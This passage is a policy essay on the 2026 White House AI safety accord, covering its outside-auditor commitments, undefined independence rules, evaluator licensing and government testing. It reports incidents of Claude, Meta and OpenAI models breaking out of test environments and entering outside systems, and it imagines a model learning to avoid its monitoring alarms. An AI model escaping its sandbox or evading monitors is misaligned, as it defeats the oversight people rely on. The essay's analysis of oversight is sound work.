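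Anthropic and OpenAI tested models that were already on sale, so the results could not delay a release. Access was also voluntary, and a company that tests a competitor's models needs an account that the competitor can close. Around the time the results appeared, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the tests. Regular cross-testing would work better if a public body chose the tests, held both companies' results until they were complete and published them together.

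## The outside auditors promised in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an agreement that commits each company to have outsiders check its safety controls. Before that, AI developers had mostly decided for themselves, one project at a time, whether to use outside reviewers, as Anthropic did with METR. The agreement is voluntary and contains almost nothing about who the outsiders should be.

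The accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump's signature makes the US government a party to the accord, whereas under EU product law the state supervises the assessors.

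The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits" but gives no dates. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the layers clause by clause. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force in early December, and that the White House published them on X. The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

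| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave; keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
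| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Neither the accord nor the list of deadlines names an auditor or sets a date by which the auditors must finish. METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic took about eleven weeks, so an auditor that starts in January and works at a similar pace would not report before late March, and a company could release a new model in the meantime.

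The order of the deadlines could create a conflict of interest. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so it may ask the auditor for advice on those standards. The auditor would then have to judge controls it helped to design. Executives may also choose the auditor before the board committee first meets. Companies that already have such a committee should let it choose the auditor, because the executives responsible for the controls have more reason to prefer a lenient one.

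### What the auditor would examine

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", meaning as the company itself intended. The auditor does not have to judge whether the controls are strict enough or whether a model is safe to release.

Suppose a developer sets its monitoring software to raise an alarm after a model has tried five times to break into an outside computer. The auditor runs a test, hears the alarm after the fifth attempt, and reports that the control works, but nobody has asked whether a single attempt should trigger the alarm. The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act had the same weakness, because auditors measured platforms against the platforms' own benchmarks.

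Checking existing controls is still useful, because some of them have failed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An outside auditor who tried to get out of such an environment might have found the weakness before a model did, without having to settle the hard question of how much safety is enough.

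### Four things the accord leaves undefined

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and use of AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

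The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers at least two professions. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, while auditors know how to test a company's procedures and evidence. Desai considers both kinds of expertise necessary and argues that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The word "or" lets a company hire only one kind of expert. An accounting firm might confirm that staff reviewed every alarm without noticing that the model had learned to avoid triggering it. A group of machine learning researchers might test the model thoroughly but never find out that managers ignore the alarms.

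The accord calls the auditor "independent" but does not list any ties that would disqualify a firm. The text would allow a company to hire the firm that designed its monitoring system the previous summer, limit the audit to cybersecurity, and offer the same firm a much larger consulting contract for the following year. The Digital Services Act's ban on related services would exclude that firm, and the EU's medical device rules would impose a cooling-off period on its individual advisers.

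Anthropic's paid evaluator, Accenture, is also a large customer of Anthropic. The accord gives no basis for deciding whether Accenture is independent enough. The companies could adopt existing rules, such as the AEF-1 standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, but they have not promised to.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to show the report to the government, its customers or the public. According to Webindia123, the signatories still expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If the report stays confidential, outsiders cannot see what the auditor examined or left out. A lenient auditor would then run little risk of being exposed, and the accord provides no penalty for lenient auditing.

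Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a description of a weak control could help an attacker. But a company could at least publish the auditor's name and other business with the company, the scope of the work and the overall conclusion without revealing how to break into its systems.

The accord does not define the independence of the board committee either. Directors with no job at the company may still owe their seats to its founder. If the founder controls most of the votes, he or she may replace a committee that insists on delaying a model.

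### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties to a client before work begins and to document how they manage conflicts. She also wants them to meet minimum qualifications, use defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews. Their reports should state clearly what they cover. She thinks the real test comes when the developer disputes an unwelcome finding or tries to narrow the scope.

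A second audit firm, A-LIGN, also called for rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the name of A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan, argues that a credible audit market protects the public and protects careful auditors from competitors who do poor work for less money. Gujarat's old audit system supports this argument, because the going price there was too low to cover a proper audit, so an honest firm could not match it.

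Schellman and A-LIGN both sell this kind of service, as Desai's article discloses about Schellman, her firm. They could profit from rules that make audits more demanding or exclude some competitors. Desai suggests accreditation where appropriate, and Schellman already offers accredited AI assurance. A strict accreditation requirement could therefore favour Schellman over a specialist such as METR, which no accreditation body supervises but which probably knows more about the most capable models.

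They are right about the gap despite their commercial interest, as anyone can confirm by reading the one-page text. Serious conflict of interest rules would also cost audit firms money, because they would have to turn down consulting work for the developers they audit. A fair version of Desai's proposals would let specialists qualify by demonstrating their skill, for example by finding faults planted in a test system, as NIST requires of laboratories that test cryptographic modules.

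Desai cites one attempt to combine the two professions. The American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs an examination of a firm's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Repetition suits AI because a result from January may no longer hold in April. But Desai adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise, independence or accountability.

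### The case for a voluntary agreement

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that he had seen "tremendous self-policing" among developers. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that he also argued that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. He expects the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse the models.

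The signatories presented safety as good business. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang: "Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start", and the signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Until then, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models become more capable.

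Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies are due to hire auditors three months after signing the accord. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the main duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. Legislation can also become outdated. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

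Trump's point about complexity is much weaker, because it applies equally to the accord's external auditors. They will achieve little unless outsiders can understand the models with enough access and time, and if outsiders can, a regulator could employ some of them too.

Huang's argument is stronger, but it depends on what customers can see. A bank choosing between two AI models will reward the safer developer only if it can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which it cannot do when the reports are confidential and the auditors' ties are undisclosed. The companies' commercial interest in trust is therefore a reason to publish more about the audits, which they could do without any new law.

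There is also evidence against relying on self-policing. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. As at Boeing, employees knew about a danger but had difficulty getting managers to act. The accord's internal team could face the same difficulty, because it works for those managers. Its findings also go to the board committee, which may help if the directors ask questions.

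Opinions outside the government and the companies differ. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. The two views can be reconciled, because a voluntary audit this winter does not prevent a legal duty later, unless politicians treat the audit as a reason to abandon the duty. In response to the accord, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

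### Who would approve the evaluators

Under the accord, each company decides whether an auditor is good enough. A law could give that decision to a public authority, but the proposals differ on whether to do so. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Several state bills would instead have the state license private "independent verification organisations" to assess AI developers.

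Anthropic would be a client of these evaluators, so it benefits from being free to choose among them. But there is also a reasonable argument against licensing them, because very few organisations can test the most capable models. Slow or badly designed licensing could leave developers with no one to hire, as the EU's delays in designating notified bodies suggest.

A licence would let legislators set the missing rules on consultancy, income from a single client and cooling-off periods, and let an authority remove an evaluator that broke them. It would not remove the financial pressure. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated throughout the years it certified PIP, and PIP still chose and paid it. If licences were issued by states and developers could use an evaluator from any of them, a state with weak supervision might also attract the most lenient firms.

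None of this will affect the first audits under the accord. Duball writes that when the companies signed it, Trump opposed federal legislation, Congress was at an impasse, and state legislatures had concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

### Whether a government evaluator would be more independent

If private evaluators depend on developers for fees, an obvious remedy is for the government to test the models. The United States already has a body for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST. A public evaluator does not lose income or future contracts when it criticises a company.

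The centre can still come under pressure from its own government. The Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and a president has good reason to want to know quickly if a new model could help someone attack a power grid. But informal reporting is a concern because written reports through the normal chain of command leave a record that Congress or a court can examine later. After a phone call, nobody outside can tell whether an official asked for a fact or suggested a conclusion.

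The White House also has a stake in the results. Trump signed the accord alongside the companies, compared it to a constitution and, as Basu writes, increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A finding that one of the six companies had ignored its own controls would embarrass him as well as the company. The administration could also want a harsh report on a company it dislikes. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" of Trump's political movement, and if the government published an unfavourable report on Anthropic, readers would wonder whether the model or politics had caused it.

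Public employment therefore replaces a commercial conflict of interest with a political one. The Boeing case involved both, since FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after the company objected. Political pressure may be easier to limit by law, because legislators can regulate an agency's procedures in more detail than a private firm's hopes of future business. They could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to record every contact with the White House about a pending evaluation and to publish its conclusions on a set date after testing, with only security-sensitive details removed.

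The centre would also need a legal right of access, or it would depend on developers' goodwill as METR does.
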